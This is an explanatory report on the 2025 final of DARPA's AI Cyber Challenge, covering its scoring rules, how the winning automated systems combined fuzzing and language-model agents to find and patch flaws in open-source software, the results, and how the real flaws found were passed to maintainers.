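# The 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: the winning teams and their results

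## How the final was run and scored, and how the three winning systems worked

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a two-year contest in which teams built programs that find and fix security flaws in open-source software without human help. The US defence research agency DARPA ran it with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. DARPA announced the winners on 8 August 2025 at DEF CON 33, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Team Atlanta won $4 million for first place, Trail of Bits won $3 million for second, and Theori won $1.5 million for third.

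Team Atlanta consists of experts from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Trail of Bits is a small security company in New York. Theori's team has AI researchers and security professionals in the US and South Korea, and DARPA (2025) credits Theori with eight wins in the finals of DEF CON's own hacking contest. The other four finalists were All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain (led from Texas A&M University), Shellphish (Arizona State), 42-b3yond-6ug (Northwestern) and Lacrosse (the research firm SIFT).

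A security flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to crash it, read private data or run commands on the machine. The classic example in C is code that writes past the end of a block of memory. A patch is a change to the source code that removes the flaw. The standard automatic way to find flaws is fuzzing, in which a computer runs the program on many automatically varied inputs until one makes it fail. Someone must first write a harness, a small program that feeds those inputs into one part of the project. Fuzzing is inexpensive and can run continuously, but random variation rarely produces an input that satisfies a strict file format or a chain of logical conditions. Large language models can analyze the code and infer what such an input must look like, and the contest was largely a bet that combining the two methods would work well. Each team entered one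 program, which DARPA called a cyber reasoning system.

### From 42 entrants to seven finalists

AIxCC used real open-source code. In DARPA's earlier contest, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, Team Atlanta recalls that systems worked on an artificial platform with only seven system calls (requests a program can make of its operating system).

The new contest opened in August 2023. In early 2024, seven small companies, including Trail of Bits (2024), received $1 million each to build an entry. There were 42 entrants, but DARPA (2024) received only "nearly 40" working systems for the semifinal, which it held at DEF CON in August 2024. The organisers planted flaws in copies of five well-known projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx, for the systems to find and patch. According to Trail of Bits (2024), each system had only four hours and $100 of language-model queries per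 challenge. Together, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas, a member of 42-b3yond-6ug, says 59 were planted. The top seven teams received $2 million each and a year to improve their systems, on condition that they publish the code afterwards.

The semifinal also exposed faults in the contest. *SoK* (2026), a study of the final by Zhang, Park and colleagues, draws on the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems. (The researchers have ties to the contest, and their institutions include Georgia Tech, Texas A&M, SIFT and Kudu Dynamics, which helped organise it.) The study describes a semifinal rule that let a team score for a patch only if its own system had first shown how to trigger the flaw. This hurt systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery, so the organisers dropped the rule. They also stopped preparing each project differently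 and adopted the set-up of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects, which supplies harnesses and build scripts in a common form. They increased the allowance as well, to $1,000 or more per challenge according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025).

### The scored round

Three unscored exhibition rounds preceded the scored round. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's technical report, dates the exhibition rounds to 1 April, 6 May and 5 June 2025, and the scored round to 26 June. Over the three exhibition rounds, the number of challenges rose from 2 to 15 and then 30, while the shortest deadline fell from two days to six hours.

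In the scored round, the systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. The organisers' server sent out up to eight challenges at a time, and each system had to build the code, look for flaws and send back its findings. Each team could use up to $85,000 of computing on Microsoft's Azure cloud and up to $50,000 of credits for commercial language models. The amount a team spent did not affect its score (Theori, 2025).

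Zhang and colleagues count 53 challenges, while the Atlantis report gives 55. Five of the 53 had no harness, and the organisers did not score them. The 48 scored challenges came from 24 projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The smallest project was libexif, a photo-metadata library with 16,000 lines of code, and the largest was the network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million. The organisers planted most of the 63 flaws in these challenges. They modelled them on past flaws but wrote new ones by hand so that a language model could not reproduce the answer from its training data. Some challenges had no planted flaw and were included so that teams could look for previously unknown flaws already in the real project, which also earned points.

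The final had 48 challenges of two kinds. In the 16 full scans, a system had 12 hours to find any flaw that a harness could reach. In the 32 delta scans, it also received a code change and had 6 hours, and only flaws that the change had introduced or made reachable counted. Full scans simulate the release of a new version, and delta scans simulate the merging of a contribution.

### How the points worked

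A system could send in four kinds of submission. A proof of vulnerability is an input that makes the program fail, showing that an attacker can trigger the flaw. A patch removes the flaw. A SARIF judgement is a system's verdict on whether a SARIF report, a flaw warning in a standard file format used by code-checking tools, is correct. The organisers sent out 13 of these reports, 8 true and 5 false. A bundle links a proof, a patch or a SARIF report as belonging to the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues explain the weights by how much of a developer's time each submission saves or wastes. A patch solves the problem outright, a proof only demonstrates it, and a wrong bundle makes a developer investigate a connection that does not exist.

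| Submission | Full points | Raises accuracy | Lowers accuracy | No effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 2 | One working proof per flaw | An input that triggers nothing | More proofs of the same flaw |
| Patch | 6 | A patch in the smallest set that fixes every proven flaw | A patch that does not build, stops no proof or repeats another | A patch that breaks the project's functional tests |
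| SARIF judgement | 1 | A correct verdict | A wrong verdict | – |
| Bundle | −7 to +7 | Every link correct | Any link wrong | – |

Speed mattered as well. The organisers multiplied the points for proofs, patches and SARIF judgements by a time factor:

time factor = 0.5 + remaining time / (2 × total time)

An immediate submission therefore earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. A bundle was worth half the combined score of its proof and patch, plus 1 point if it linked the proof to a SARIF report and 2 if it linked the patch to one. If any link was wrong, the bundle's score became negative.

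The accuracy multiplier then scaled the total for the challenge. With r as the share of accurate submissions among those that were either accurate or inaccurate, the formula was:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Suppose a system submits a proof one hour into a 12-hour challenge. With eleven hours left, the time factor is 0.5 + 11/24, or 0.958, and the proof earns 1.92 points. A patch after two hours earns 5.50. Correctly bundling the two adds half their sum, 3.71, for a total of 11.13. If half of the system's submissions on that challenge were wrong, the multiplier is 0.9375 and the total drops to 10.43. The penalty is small unless accuracy is low. A system loses about 0.01% of its points at 90% accuracy and about 41% at 20%. An incorrect bundle would reduce this system's score more. If it had bundled its proof with a valid patch for a different flaw, the 3.71 would have been subtracted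 instead of added, leaving 3.71 points before the multiplier.

The organisers also ran each patch against every proof that any team had submitted for the flaw, along with proofs of their own, and then examined it by hand. A patch that blocked only one route to a flaw could fail because a rival had found another.

### Atlantis

Team Atlanta's main worry was that a single bug would stop everything, and it came close to finding out. Hours before the deadline for handing in the system, a last test turned up a rule that skipped patching for any file with "fuzz" in its path. The rule was there to keep Atlantis from modifying harnesses. But the organisers had put "ossfuzz" into the names of their test projects, so the rule would have switched off patching altogether. (None of the projects in the scored round turned out to have such a name.)

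Team Atlanta generally guarded against failure by building several systems that shared as little as possible. It gave separate groups the same job and had them deliberately choose different methods, so that a problem that broke one flaw-finding system would probably leave the others running.

Atlantis starts a separate manager program for each challenge. The manager builds the project, sets a budget and launches two flaw-finders. One, Atlantis-Multilang, works on both languages. It leaves the project's build process nearly untouched, which makes it hard to break, and relies heavily on language models. Some of these models run as agents, which repeatedly call tools such as a code search and check the results before the next step. The agents work out what input format a harness expects, then write inputs or small programs that generate them.

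The second flaw-finder differs by programming language. Atlantis-C compiles a C project in several ways so that three different fuzzers can run side by side and share promising inputs. This is riskier because any of the special builds may fail. Atlantis-Java starts from calls that an attacker could exploit, such as one that creates a database query, and steers its search towards them. Language models help here too, but much of the search relies on older techniques such as concolic execution, which records the conditions a program checks during a run and then solves for an input that would take a different branch. Team Atlanta found that existing concolic execution tools could not handle large real projects and spent much of its effort extending them.

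The manager re-runs every candidate proof in a copy of the organisers' environment. For a delta scan, it also runs the proof on the old version of the code and discards it if that version fails too. It then compares the stack trace, the list of functions active when the code failed, with those of earlier crashes. If the trace is new, the proof goes to the organisers and the patching module at the same time.

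The team's system has eight patching agents, six of the team's own and two existing open-source ones, Aider and SWE-agent. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) explains that if all eight had raced each other, the winners would have been fast agents that tended to produce bad repairs, such as deleting the function that crashed. Each worker machine therefore tries its agents one after another, starting with those that had most often produced correct patches in development. Several workers run in parallel, and agents on different workers use models from different companies so that one company's usage limit cannot stall them all. The system accepts the first patch that passes the checks.

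To pass the checks, the patched program must compile, no longer fail when given the proof, and still pass the project's own tests. Atlantis also uses patches to recognise duplicates. If an existing patch stops a newly found crash, the crash probably has the same cause as the earlier one and needs no patch of its own.

A patch can pass these checks and still be wrong. For example, a Java program that catches and ignores every error will pass when the proof is run again, so Team Atlanta calls its validated patches only "likely correct". Still, a proof gives the agents a concrete test for their patches. Atlantis could also write patches without a proof, but the team disabled this feature after long debate.

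### Buttercup

Trail of Bits started from the view that conventional program analysis is very good at some problems and language models at others. Its engineers fixed the order of work in advance and used a model only for narrow tasks within it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the team deliberately bet that cheap, mid-range models would be enough once people had broken the problem into small enough pieces. Its system, Buttercup, used no reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. According to the Atlantis report, Buttercup relied on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, while Atlantis relied more on stronger models such as o3.

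Buttercup finds flaws mostly by fuzzing, with the standard fuzzers libFuzzer for C and Jazzer for Java. The model writes short Python programs that produce starting inputs, which the fuzzers then vary. Some inputs are meant to reach more of the code, and others to trigger a particular class of flaw, such as a file path that leads outside its folder. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* notes that ordinary fuzzers struggle with such flaws because the input has to be meaningful text. Unlike the other two winning systems, Buttercup doesn't list suspected flaws beforehand.

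Once a proof exists, four agents repair the flaw in a fixed sequence. One finds the root cause, one chooses a strategy for the fix and one writes the code. If a step fails, the fourth reviews what went wrong and gives guidance for the next attempt. Buttercup tests each candidate patch against up to 15 proofs for each sanitizer, a checking tool built into the program that reports a particular class of error, such as a bad memory access. Using several proofs instead of one makes Buttercup more likely to catch a patch that closes only one of several routes to a flaw. As new proofs come in, Buttercup recalculates the smallest set of patches that covers them all, because a second patch for the same flaw would lower its accuracy.

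The system was also cautious with patches and SARIF reports. It never submitted a patch without a proof, and it confirmed a SARIF report only when one of its own proofs matched the location in the report. Otherwise it submitted no assessment, so it could never earn the point for identifying a false report. It was aggressive only in submitting proofs that might break other teams' patches. Extra proofs of a known flaw did not affect accuracy, so this reduced the time bonus slightly at most.

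### RoboDuck

Theori's system, RoboDuck, reverses the usual order by starting with suspected flaws, which language models investigate, and using fuzzing as a backup. Theori called it the only entry with a complete way to produce a proof without fuzzing. That claim looks too strong now that the other teams' code is public, since Zhang and colleagues found agents that write proofs in five of the seven systems. RoboDuck did go further than the other two winners in organising the whole system around suspected flaws.

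RoboDuck looks for possible bugs in several ways. For C code, it runs Infer, a conventional tool that examines code without executing it and reports whatever it cannot show to be safe. In Theori's set-up, about 99.9% of those reports were false alarms. Two language models also read the code, once function by function and once in large blocks of related files. In a delta scan the task is much easier, and two agents study the change.

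A full scan can yield tens of thousands of reports, so RoboDuck filters them twice. First, a model labels each report with one word, "likely" or "unlikely". The system uses the probability the model assigned to that word, not the word itself, to score the report from 0 to 1, at a cost of about a tenth of a cent. The top 20% go to an agent that browses the source code and decides whether each report is valid, for about 50 cents each. Filtering 10,000 reports this way would cost about $1,010, compared with $5,000 if the agent checked every one. A spending cap for each task can reduce the number of reports further.

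The surviving reports go to the proof-writing and patch-writing agents at the same time, which costs more but saves hours. To write a proof, RoboDuck first produces an encoder, a Python function that packs meaningful values, such as a user name and a password, into the raw bytes the harness expects. An agent checks with a debugger that each value arrives in the right variable, and every later attempt on that harness reuses the encoder. Three models then try in parallel to trigger the flaw, and the first success cancels the other attempts. Failed inputs go to the fuzzers as starting points. In some of Theori's tests, the fuzzers used them to crash the target before the agent did.

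When RoboDuck has a proof, it tests the patch it has already written against it and starts again if the patch fails. If it still has no proof after at least 45 minutes, it may submit the patch anyway, depending partly on how well its patches with proofs have done so far. Based on an interview with Theori before the results were announced, Trail of Bits described a ratio of up to two such speculative patches for every confirmed one.

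That ratio looks sensible under the accuracy formula. In the earlier example, three accurate submissions were worth 11.13 points. Adding two wrong patches would lower accuracy to 60% and the multiplier to 0.974, a loss of less than 0.3 points, while a correct guess halfway through the challenge would earn 4.5. But if the guesses came in a burst and twelve were wrong instead of two, accuracy would drop to 20% and the system would lose about 4.6 points, more than one correct guess could win back.

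## Results on the planted flaws, and why the teams finished in that order

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the totals were 22 of 59 found (37%) and 15 patched (25%). These totals count a flaw if at least one system found or patched it, and no single system came close to finding 54. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that Buttercup found 28 flaws and patched 19.

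Early reports give lower figures for the final, 77% found and 61% patched. These were based on DARPA's first count of 70 planted flaws, which also appears in the slides from the award ceremony, Andrew Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2025). The organisers later corrected the count to 63, which raised both percentages. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research Shellphish built on, still has 77% in its account of the final. DARPA's corrected announcement mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified". The 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 planted flaws, and 80% of the 54 that the systems found.

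The rise from 37% to 86% doesn't measure technical progress alone, because the rules also changed. The final gave the systems more time and far more money, and it no longer tied patches to a team's own proofs. Other differences favored the semifinal, whose total combined the finds of far more systems working on only five projects instead of 24.

The flaws were also different, and some in the final were fairly easy. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, wrote in *AIxCC curl details* (2025) that the ones planted in his project were "all rather straight forward" and not deeply hidden. He had not looked much at the other projects, and only six of the 63 flaws were in curl.

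### The final scores

The scoreboard in Carney's slides lists each team's points before the accuracy multiplier. The penalty column below is the difference between the sum of those points and the team's final score.

| Team | Proofs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Accuracy penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | −0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | −0.6 | 219.4 |
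| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | −16.3 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | −13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | −0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | −0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | −1.1 | 9.6 |

Team Atlanta beat Trail of Bits by 173 points, about 141 of which came from patches and bundles. A bundle's points depend on the proof and patch it links. The linking itself rarely failed. Zhang and colleagues count 91 correct bundles out of 99, and seven of the eight failures were due to a bad patch.

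42-b3yond-6ug, by contrast, earned more points for its proofs than any team except Team Atlanta. But it lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the code that submitted its patches, and it finished sixth.

### Systems that stopped during the round

The organisers released the challenges in seven phases, and Atlantis scored in all of them. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early on, but Buttercup's score stopped rising after the third phase and RoboDuck's after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the gap between the teams.

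Their best guess at the cause is Wireshark, which was added in the third phase. It has 47 harnesses, and the compiled files for each take up 20.9 GB, or about 1 TB in total. A system that does not clear its disks carefully can crash under that load. RoboDuck's logs also show that it was still querying language models about first-phase challenges during the third phase, so it had probably failed to shut down finished work. None of this is certain, because the teams chose which logs to send to the organisers.

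Stopping at that point was a serious setback because Wireshark held 12 of the 63 planted flaws, six in the third phase and six in the seventh. The organisers wrote in their notes that they meant these flaws to test patching and the handling of duplicates, and that most were easy to find by fuzzing. Team Atlanta named Wireshark as a project where Atlantis did well while other systems struggled.

Lacrosse had the worst luck, as the machine that scheduled its work ran out of memory and never recovered. After that, the system produced more than 1,200 proofs, all of the same flaw. Shellphish reported several faults of its own, including a misconfigured language-model budget.

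On the challenges built from POI, a Java library for reading Microsoft Office files, Atlantis sent the organisers only a periodic signal that it was still running. POI held seven planted flaws, a ninth of the total. Atlantis also stopped working on any patch after 30 minutes, a limit Team Atlanta needed so that the system could handle many challenges at once. For one Wireshark flaw, building the project took most of that time. One of Atlantis's patching agents later repaired the same flaw in the laboratory.

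The final order is weak evidence about which team had the best methods, because a low score could reflect either poor methods or a technical failure such as a full disk, and the organisers' records often don't show which. A high score does show that a system's methods worked, since there was no other way to earn the points.

### How accuracy decided second place

Before the accuracy multiplier, Theori led Trail of Bits by 227.0 points to 220.0. The multiplier lowered Theori's score by 16.3 points and Trail of Bits' by 0.6, so Theori finished 8.7 points behind. Trail of Bits had suspected this before the organisers released the data.

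On Carney's scoreboard, 44% of Theori's submissions were correct, compared with 89% for Trail of Bits and 91% for Team Atlanta. (DARPA's announcement credits Team Atlanta, the winner, with the highest rate of accurate submissions, but Shellphish had 95%.) Team Atlanta put Theori's 44% into the scoring formula and got a multiplier of 0.904, which would reduce Theori's score by nearly 10%. But the organisers applied the formula to each challenge separately, and the actual loss was 7.2%. Many of Theori's errors came in bursts on a few challenges, so they didn't lower its scores on the others.

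About 21 of the 55 proofs that the organisers counted for Theori were wrong as well, so RoboDuck's habit of submitting some patches without a proof can't explain all of the team's errors. Zhang and colleagues suspect that RoboDuck wrote many patches in parallel without checking well enough for duplicates.

Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches that had no proof. At three to six points each, depending on speed, they would have earned 9 to 18 points before the multiplier. That is about the size of Theori's whole penalty, so submitting patches without proof may have gained it roughly as many points as it lost. Theori would have finished second if it had avoided a little over half of the penalty.

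### What simple methods could do on the same flaws

Because outages had distorted the scores, Zhang and colleagues tried to find out how hard the flaws were. They ran a few simple methods on all 63 flaws in the laboratory to see which ones a finalist's system should have been able to handle. The study appeared at USENIX Security in August 2026.

Finalists and staff of the organiser helped write the study, and a gift from Team Atlanta helped pay for it. Even so, the main result of the re-tests is unflattering to the finalists. The study estimates that a system that only applied these simple methods, but did so reliably, would have placed in the top three.

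The simple method for finding flaws was to run several fuzzers in parallel, without a language model. The researchers gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours and combined the results of three runs. They fuzzed only the harnesses that led to a planted flaw, whereas the contest systems had to divide their effort among all of a project's harnesses (up to 55).

Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, with 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs more often expect input in a strict format such as XML. Many of the Java flaws make a program hang or run out of memory instead of crashing, and fuzzers handle such failures poorly. The fuzzers also had worse starting inputs for the Java projects.

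The contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, so the systems could use the code change to decide where to look. Others required, for example, an input that matched a text pattern or one that caused harm only after the program decompressed it.

Zhang and colleagues give most of the credit for these finds to language models. Buttercup, RoboDuck and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain's system added little besides language models to ordinary fuzzing, yet each found several flaws that fuzzing had missed. Atlantis and 42-b3yond-6ug's system also used conventional techniques to steer their fuzzers towards the changed code, but this steering produced no delta-scan finds that the other systems missed. The argument is reasonable but indirect, since the researchers did not re-run any system without its language models.

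The totals imply that the seven systems together missed only two of the 34 flaws that fuzzing could find. Individual systems missed many more, often for mundane reasons:

- One flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux, makes the program crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times by default, but some systems tried it once and threw a valid proof away.
- An arithmetic error in the video decoder dav1d shows up only with a particular sanitizer. Several teams had included it, but only Buttercup handled the flaw correctly.
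- Five flaws in shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy, lie in the same function and differ only by line number. Some systems took them for duplicates of one flaw.

Seven flaws were missed by both the fuzzers and the contest systems. In one curl challenge, the dangerous input had to be encrypted and then encoded as text, and the models made too many small mistakes in those steps. In PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, one harness led to six flaws that caused hangs or exhausted memory. The fuzzers kept running into the first hang, so they never reached the deeper flaws. The hangs also looked so alike that systems treated different flaws as one.

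### How often the patches were right

Zhang and colleagues also gave the 63 flaws to two simple patching agents. MultiRetrieval, a small agent taken from Atlantis, searches the code and writes a fix. Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both received the organisers' proof and the crash report for every flaw, so they didn't have to find the flaws themselves. They had three runs per flaw and could write up to three patches in each run.

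MultiRetrieval fixed 31 flaws and Claude Code fixed 33. Together they fixed 36 different flaws. The contest systems missed 9 of those 36 but fixed 16 that neither agent did. Most of the systems contained agents at least as good as these two, so the nine misses probably had other causes, such as an outage, a failure to find a proof of the flaw, or too many proofs queued at once.

Most of the 36 needed only a textbook repair, such as adding a missing length check near the point of the crash. The 16 that only the contest systems fixed often needed a less obvious repair. For example, Mongoose, a small networking library, is compiled from one merged copy of its source files, but the crash reports list the original files. The two agents patched the originals and missed the merged copy, which some contest systems patched correctly.

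The agents' patches were worse than the automatic checks suggested. Two experts read each patch that had passed those checks and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%).

One rejected patch was for a library that unpacks archives. An archive can contain a symbolic link, a small file that points to another location, and an attacker can use one to make the library write outside the intended folder. The right repair is to check where the link leads without changing it. The patch instead rewrote relative links, such as "the folder next to this one", as full paths on the current machine. This blocked the attack and passed the tests, but it also rewrote links in harmless archives, and those links would break if someone moved the unpacked folder. Other rejected patches put a fixed limit on a loop that should have ended by itself, or blocked one way of triggering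 a flaw but not another.

The two best contest systems did better than the agents. The organisers judged 31 of Atlantis's 37 counted patches correct (84%) and 19 of Buttercup's 24 (79%). RoboDuck had 20 correct patches, one more than Buttercup, but it made 63 attempts (32%). The contest and laboratory figures aren't strictly comparable, because the contest systems mostly patched flaws they had already triggered, while the agents had to attempt all 63 flaws. The organisers also tested contest patches against proofs from every team, a harder test than the agents' patches faced before review.

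Testing a patch against several proofs and using a model to critique it before submission probably helped. Shellphish's system also fuzzed the patched program for five minutes, and all 11 of its counted patches were correct. With so few patches, this result may partly reflect which flaws the system attempted.

Of the seven Java flaws that no contest system or agent fixed, four were infinite loops. A crash usually leaves a stack trace that shows an agent where to start reading, but a program that hangs gives it much less information.

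The two agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Zhang and colleagues chose it because the teams could have used it in the contest and because its training data ended in October 2024, before the challenges existed. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) has since tested ten combinations of agent and model, with five newer models, on 63 crashes from the final. Zhang and colleagues call the performance in that test "striking", so the error rates of 38% and 46% probably overstate how often a current agent gets a patch wrong.

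## Previously unknown flaws found in real open-source projects

Each of the seven systems in the final found at least one previously unknown flaw, even Lacrosse, which scored less than 10 points in the round. The semifinal a year earlier had turned up only one, which Team Atlanta's system found and patched in the database engine SQLite.

Counts of the previously unknown flaws found in the final range from 18 to 27. DARPA announced 18 on the day of the awards. Zhang and colleagues, working from the organisers' data, list 25. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which handled the reports to the affected projects, counts 27. Woeste gives OSTIF's account in *Hack to the Future*.

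| Count | Date | Flaws | In C | In Java | Patched by the systems | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | August 2025 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 11 | not given |
| Zhang and colleagues | February 2026 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Woeste (OSTIF) | May 2026 | 27 | not given | not given | not given | 6 named |

None of the three explains why its count differs from the others. DARPA's figure was an early one, and Carney's slides from the ceremony said more information would follow once the projects had heard about the flaws. Some of the gap may also come from differences in how each party grouped the flaws, though this is a guess. Zhang and colleagues list three integer overflows in shadowsocks-libev separately, and nine flaws in PDFBox, so a count that merged flaws with a common cause would be lower.

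The lists of projects don't match either. Woeste names curl, shadowsocks-libev, healthcare-data-harmonization, hertzbeat, little-cms and mongoose. Zhang and colleagues list those six plus systemd, Wireshark, PDFBox and POI, and the four additional projects account for 15 of their 25 flaws. Woeste says elsewhere that POI would not treat such findings as security problems, so Woeste's list may include only the projects that ended up with something to fix.

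According to Carney's slides, all 11 patches were for Java flaws, and the systems wrote three of them without a proof. The slides also mark one of the six C flaws, in systemd, as a "replay" without explaining the term. It may be the C flaw that DARPA says the project's maintainers found and patched in parallel.

Team Atlanta credits its system, Atlantis, with finding six real flaws, three in C and three in Java, but that count includes the SQLite flaw from the semifinal. According to Carney's slides, Team Atlanta won the award for the most real flaws found, and Theori won the award for the most found in Java.

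### What the flaws were

Zhang and colleagues list 15 Java flaws, 13 of them in PDFBox and POI. Eight are stack overflows, six exhaust the computer's memory, and one is a "class not found" error. A stack overflow happens when a function keeps calling itself, for example on a document with thousands of nested elements, until the program runs out of the memory reserved for such calls. An attacker who can upload a file to a server might use a stack overflow or memory exhaustion to bring the service down, but neither would normally let the attacker read private data or run commands.

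The ten C flaws are more varied. Four are signed integer overflows, in which a calculation gives a number too large for the space set aside for it. In two cases, the program detected an error and aborted. The other four are a memory leak, an invalid memory access in curl, and two buffer overflows, one in curl and one in Wireshark.

The buffer overflows are the most likely to be serious, because C code that writes outside its memory can sometimes give an attacker control of the program. But these labels come from the sanitizers, which record how a program failed, not what an attacker could do with the failure. A "buffer overflow" in a sanitizer report can be a harmless read of one byte too many. Zhang and colleagues give no severity ratings, and they deliberately left out the details because some of the flaws were still unpatched.

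Many of the planted Java flaws let an attacker run a command or reach files outside the intended folder, and the systems found a good number of these. None of the real Java flaws they found allowed either. Perhaps well-known projects contain few such flaws that an existing harness can reach.

Twelve of the 48 scored challenges had no planted flaws. The systems found real flaws in only two of these, healthcare-data-harmonization and the monitoring tool hertzbeat. They found none in the other ten, which included the encryption library OpenSSL and a version of curl. Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, wondered in *AIxCC curl details* whether the curl challenge was a "trick question". The three real curl flaws came from a different challenge, which had planted flaws as well.

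The systems found all 25 flaws in challenges from the second and third of the round's seven phases. More reliable systems might have found more, since Buttercup and RoboDuck had stopped working by the end of the fourth phase, but Atlantis ran to the end and found none in later challenges.

### From the contest to the maintainers

Open-source maintainers already receive many poor bug reports written with AI, and the organisers did not want to add to them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation body that advised the contest, therefore brought in OSTIF. OSTIF chose the security company Ada Logics to check every candidate flaw before anyone contacted a project. Ada Logics re-ran the failures over several rounds and reproduced all 27, consulting the teams and Kudu Dynamics along the way. Some reports to maintainers included a patch that one of the systems had written.

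Reproducing a failure shows that the bug is real. Whether it is a security flaw is up to the project, and Woeste reports several reasons why some of the findings fell short:

- The project had changed the code between the contest and the re-run, and the bug had gone.
- OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the bugs, and the project had not yet fixed it.
- The finding lay outside the project's threat model, its statement of which attacks it promises to resist.

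Woeste gives POI as an example of the last. Under its threat model, users should "Expect any type of Exception when processing documents", so a program that opens untrusted files with POI has to cope when POI fails. All four POI flaws on Zhang and colleagues' list are stack overflows or memory exhaustion, so this rule seems to exclude them. Woeste does not say how many of the 27 were ruled out for any of these reasons, so the published accounts show only that the final uncovered fewer than 27 real security flaws.

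The teams may have caused some of the early fixes. Woeste thinks they probably gave their harnesses to the projects before Ada Logics had finished, and the projects' own fuzzing then found the same bugs. Woeste concludes that a system should read a project's security policy and filter its findings before reporting them. Filtering would not have helped in the contest, where a stack overflow in POI earned points like any other flaw.

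There is less evidence from the projects that received the reports. OSTIF asked them for feedback, but Woeste quotes none of it. Stenberg wrote in October 2025, more than two months after the awards, that he was still waiting for details of some of the teams' scans of curl. Because curl had recently received more than 600 potential issues from another company's AI tool, he also suspected that the teams' real difficulty had been separating the planted flaws from everything else their tools reported.

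Neither Woeste nor Zhang and colleagues give CVE numbers, the identifiers the industry uses to catalogue publicly known flaws. Without them, an outsider can't look up what a flaw allowed an attacker to do, or whether users have a fixed version.

### Release of the systems

Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori and Shellphish released their systems as open source on the day of the awards, and Carney's slides listed the other three for release later in August. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* now links to all seven, along with the organisers' server software, their scoring program and SHERPA, a tool that writes new harnesses.

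The published contest version of Atlantis is hard to use because it needs Microsoft's cloud, cluster-management software and accounts with several model providers. Team Atlanta therefore began a simpler version for a single workstation. It also gave $2 million, half of its prize, to its laboratory at Georgia Tech for research, scholarships and continued bug hunting. OpenSSF now hosts two projects that grew out of the contest: OSS-CRS, which Team Atlanta uses for its own bug hunting, and FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team's system.

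### The prize-funded hunt

When DARPA announced the winners, it and ARPA-H offered the finalists another $1.4 million in prizes for bringing their technology into software important to critical infrastructure. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* described the money as a reward for teams that could demonstrate such deployment. In practice, the teams earned it by finding and fixing flaws in important software, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA reviewed their proposals and tracked how they dealt with the software's maintainers.

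By the time the search ended in March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 commercial and open-source projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis. DARPA paid out $830,000, about 59% of the money available.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that each team could earn up to $200,000, "with a maximum of $10,000 per project". The first figure fits, since $200,000 for each of seven teams is $1.4 million. The per-project limit is harder to reconcile with the $830,000 payout, which would have required at least 83 awards, with several teams repeatedly earning the maximum for the same projects. DARPA more likely paid per flaw, since 83 flaws at $10,000 each come to exactly $830,000, but its prize announcement doesn't give the terms.

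### What the teams found on their own

The fourth-place team has the most detailed record. By February 2026, FuzzingBrain had reported 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Some of these flaws are probably also among the 83, because the search was still running, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

The organisers supplied the fuzzing harnesses in the contest, but here the team had a language model read each library's functions and write new harnesses. The team then fuzzed each target for at least 20 hours. A badly written harness can crash a library by calling it in a way no real program would, so the team checked every crash for this problem before reporting it. The team says under 5% of its reports were false.

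The team rated four of its flaws critical, 18 high, 32 medium and three low, leaving five unrated. One of the high-rated flaws was in simdutf, a text-conversion library that the JavaScript runtimes Node.js and Bun depend on. One of the library's functions could read past the end of its memory, and the maintainers soon released a fix. Other entries are much less serious. Judging by their names, two of the six flaws in the printing system CUPS seem to be in the project's own fuzzing code, which ordinary users never run.

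Maintainers' responses varied widely. CUPS, simdutf and the data-format library Apache Avro fixed their flaws within days, while the Bluetooth software BlueZ had fixed none of its five. PDFBox accepted fixes for three flaws in which a malformed file caused an error, including one where the file made PDFBox try to create an array of negative size. PDFBox and POI are both Apache Software Foundation projects, but such reports would probably have been out of scope under POI's threat model.

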